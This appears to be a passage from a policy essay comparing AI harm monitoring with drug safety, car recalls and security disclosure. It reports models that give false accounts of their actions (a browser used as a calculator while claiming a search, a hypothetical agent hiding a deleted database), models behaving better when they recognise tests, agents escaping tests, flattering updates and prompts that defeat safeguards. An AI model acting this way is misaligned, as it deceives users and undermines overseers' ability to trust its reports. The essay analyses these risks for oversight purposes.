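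Investigators can also write the definition after the first cases appear, as they did for TTS. AI developers can then apply it to any old conversations they still have, which is far faster than it would be for European hospitals to go back and test stored blood. But no blood test exists for emotional dependence on a chatbot, and the mental health experts who graded answers for OpenAI often disagreed. A count that depends so heavily on the grader can still show a large change if the same people grade before and after it.

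### Who would notice and report

The person who stopped taking the tablets has no reason to connect a stroke in November with a conversation in June. Other victims may never have used the AI, like the Australian patient whose medical record contained a false entry about drug use. Sidhu and colleagues write that providers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms and depend entirely on reports from those affected. But those people can't detect a small rise in a common illness either.

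Human reports remain useful for failures that somebody can see, even when a company has automatic monitoring. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people had reported 38.3% of the incidents. Many of these were presumably technical faults rather than injuries, so the share of harmful advice that people report could be quite different.

Drug safety monitoring relies on doctors, who see many patients, know what is unusual and in some cases have a legal duty to report. No comparable profession watches over chatbot users. This difference is easy to exaggerate, since doctors fail to report most drug reactions and NHTSA has always relied on reports from ordinary drivers.

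Some professionals are also well placed to notice harm from AI. Programmers see what coding agents do, and teachers and psychiatrists meet people who talk to chatbots for hours. Balendran and colleagues point out that doctors who spot an AI system's errors often have no effective way to report them, and suggest something like programmers' public bug trackers, with private databases for sensitive details. A doctor who asks a stroke patient about medicines could also ask whether a chatbot had given any advice about them. This would not reveal a 2% rise, but it might uncover a few cases in which the advice was plainly wrong and the conversation still exists.

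### Shared failures and attackers

A drug harms a few patients because their bodies differ, but every copy of a model is the same, so a bad update can reach all its users almost at once. The flattering version of GPT-4o did so over two days. If an update to ChatGPT caused a failure in one conversation in a thousand, and each user had ten conversations a week, it would cause about 71,000 failures in the first hour.

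Developers can limit this by releasing an update in stages. On the same assumption, one per cent of ChatGPT's users would have about 17 million conversations in a day, enough for about 17 cases of a one-in-a-million failure. No vaccine maker can run a trial that large in a day. But developers can still miss a problem that nobody is measuring, however large the trial, as OpenAI did with flattery.

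Identical copies also violate the Poisson formula's assumption that cases arise independently. If ten thousand agents read the same misleading web page in an afternoon, there will be ten thousand failures with a single cause, and next week there may be none. Disproportionality fails when competing models share a weakness, because no product stands out if they all have the same fault. Bommasani and colleagues note that a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats other companies' models too. They recommend passing such findings to all the companies affected, which nobody at NHTSA did when Takata's inflators first burst in Hondas.

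An attacker is a more serious difficulty, because the past failure rate no longer predicts the future one. A dangerous answer that ordinary users get once in a million conversations may become routine after somebody finds the wording that produces it. Drug makers have faced deliberate harm too. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in shops around Chicago, killing seven people. The bottles were removed without anyone first calculating a reporting rate.

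Computer security has better methods for this than drug safety does. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, the company repairs it, and the flaw is then made public. One well-documented report is enough, even if the flaw has rarely caused harm so far. The United States set up its first centre for coordinating this work after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are larger.

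AI companies have sometimes discouraged independent safety research. Their terms of service often forbid it, and researchers who break those terms risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal safe harbour like the one security testers have.

### Systems that give false accounts

Takata's staff misreported the condition of its airbag inflators, but a language model, unlike an inflator, can itself give a false account of what it did. For example, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. An agent that had just deleted a database might tell the customer that the database had been empty.

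Investigators need not rely on the model's account if other software keeps the records. The database, for example, has its own list of the commands it receives. The developer has to store such records where the agent cannot alter them. California's law requires developers to report some kinds of deception even when no one is injured, but they can report only what they have discovered.

Tests before release can be less reliable for AI models than for drugs. The 3/n rule assumes that a product behaves the same way in the test as in use, but models can often recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises one, 3,000 tests without a failure show that the failure is rarer than one in 1,000 under test conditions, but they may show nothing about real use. Surveillance after release therefore matters even more for such a model than for a drug.

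### Harms too large to count

Counting reports of harm works because the first few cases give a warning that protects later users. US authorities, for example, paused a vaccine after six cases. But if a single AI failure could kill thousands of people, it would be wrong for a regulator to wait for a third report.

Before a serious failure, investigators can count smaller ones of the same kind. Aviation collects reports of near misses for this purpose, but Sidhu and colleagues say that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Agents' early escapes from OpenAI's tests in May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, were near misses of this sort.

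Engineers can also test each safeguard separately. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million times, and 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure would be enough to support the 1% figures. But if a single cause, such as a stolen administrator's password, disables all three once in 10,000 times, the true risk is at least a hundred times higher, and testing the safeguards separately would never reveal it. Bommasani and colleagues accept simulations and deliberate attacks on a system as evidence for policy alongside observed harm, and for the largest harms there may be little other evidence.

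### Repair

AI's clearest advantage over both older industries is that a developer can withdraw a product quickly and easily. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day without having to track down users, whereas carmakers are still replacing Takata's inflators after more than ten years. An AI developer can also act on weaker evidence than a vaccine regulator needs, because users lose little if a suspect model is withdrawn while the developer investigates.

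The ease of updating AI systems also creates problems. An update that fixes one fault can cause another, so Balendran and colleagues want developers to check that a corrected system still performs as well as before on existing data. A company can also fix a fault without announcing it. Its competitors then don't learn to look for the same weakness, and people who have already acted on bad advice aren't told it was wrong, whereas drivers receive a notice when their car is recalled.

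When people run a model on their own computers, its provider can neither log its use nor repair it centrally. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting AI in use and found that major providers already had commercial technology for 15 of them. This assessment applies to models that run on the providers' own servers, and many of the methods are less effective elsewhere.

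Deepfake software, for example, had been copied thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and no regulator can recall it from anonymous users. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the adjusted level of deepfake incidents fell after TikTok adopted a new policy in August 2020, but not after the later international declarations and laws. It rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. One platform's policy is weak evidence, but it suggests that the companies that host and spread deepfakes may be easier to regulate than the people who run the software.

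### Whether customers will force AI to be reliable

For the coding agent, competition should largely be enough to make companies build a reliable product without any law, because a company whose AI makes mistakes should lose business to one whose AI doesn't. A customer who loses a database will complain loudly, may sue, and can move to a competitor far more easily than a driver can change cars.

The argument fails for the blood pressure advice because customers don't know about the harm. They may even prefer the worse product, just as OpenAI's test users liked the flattering update.

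Even a careful buyer's own records would not help much with rare failures. Suppose one product fails once in a million conversations and its rival fails twice. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart, a firm would need roughly 25 million conversations with each. A firm with a thousand employees who each have ten conversations a week would take more than 90 years to collect both sets.

GM forfeited $900 million in 2015, ten years after its engineers knew that the keys turned too easily. Takata agreed to pay $1 billion and went bankrupt in 2017, seventeen years after it began to falsify test data. A lawyer's questions exposed GM's faulty switch, and regulators and prosecutors pursued Takata. Neither company paid because customers had noticed the defect and gone elsewhere. Takata's direct customers, carmakers with their own engineers and laboratories, kept buying its inflators for years.

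A distant penalty also has less force than a prompt one. Imagine a GM manager in 2005 who somehow foresaw the $900 million, discounted it by 10% a year, and thought there was one chance in four that anyone would find out:

$$\frac{\$900\text{ million}}{1.1^{10}} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx \$87\text{ million}$$

That is about $33 for each of the 2.6 million cars, which was probably still more than a stiffer switch would have cost, so even on these pessimistic assumptions GM had a financial reason to fix the fault. But its engineers saw stalling as an inconvenience, and a larger fine would have made little difference to people who did not know they had a deadly defect. Takata's staff knew that their data were false, and the prospect of ruin did not stop them, perhaps because the people who altered the first reports did not expect to be at the company when it failed.

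Customers can push AI developers to fix the failures they can see, but the market can't respond to the rest until someone pools the cases and publishes a rate. Stanford HAI makes a similar point about social media companies, which did not have to monitor or report harm systematically, so lawmakers were largely unaware of the risks until a crisis. Bommasani and colleagues expect that public, independently checked information on safety would lead companies to compete on it. This is plausible, and car buyers look at crash-test ratings, but Bommasani and colleagues give no example of it happening with AI.

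Gailmard and colleagues would encourage early reports by protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. Although this could weaken a threat of punishment that was already too distant, GM would have had every reason to take the offer in 2005, when its engineers knew only that the switch was too loose. It would have escaped a fine, and NHTSA would have heard about the switch nine years earlier.
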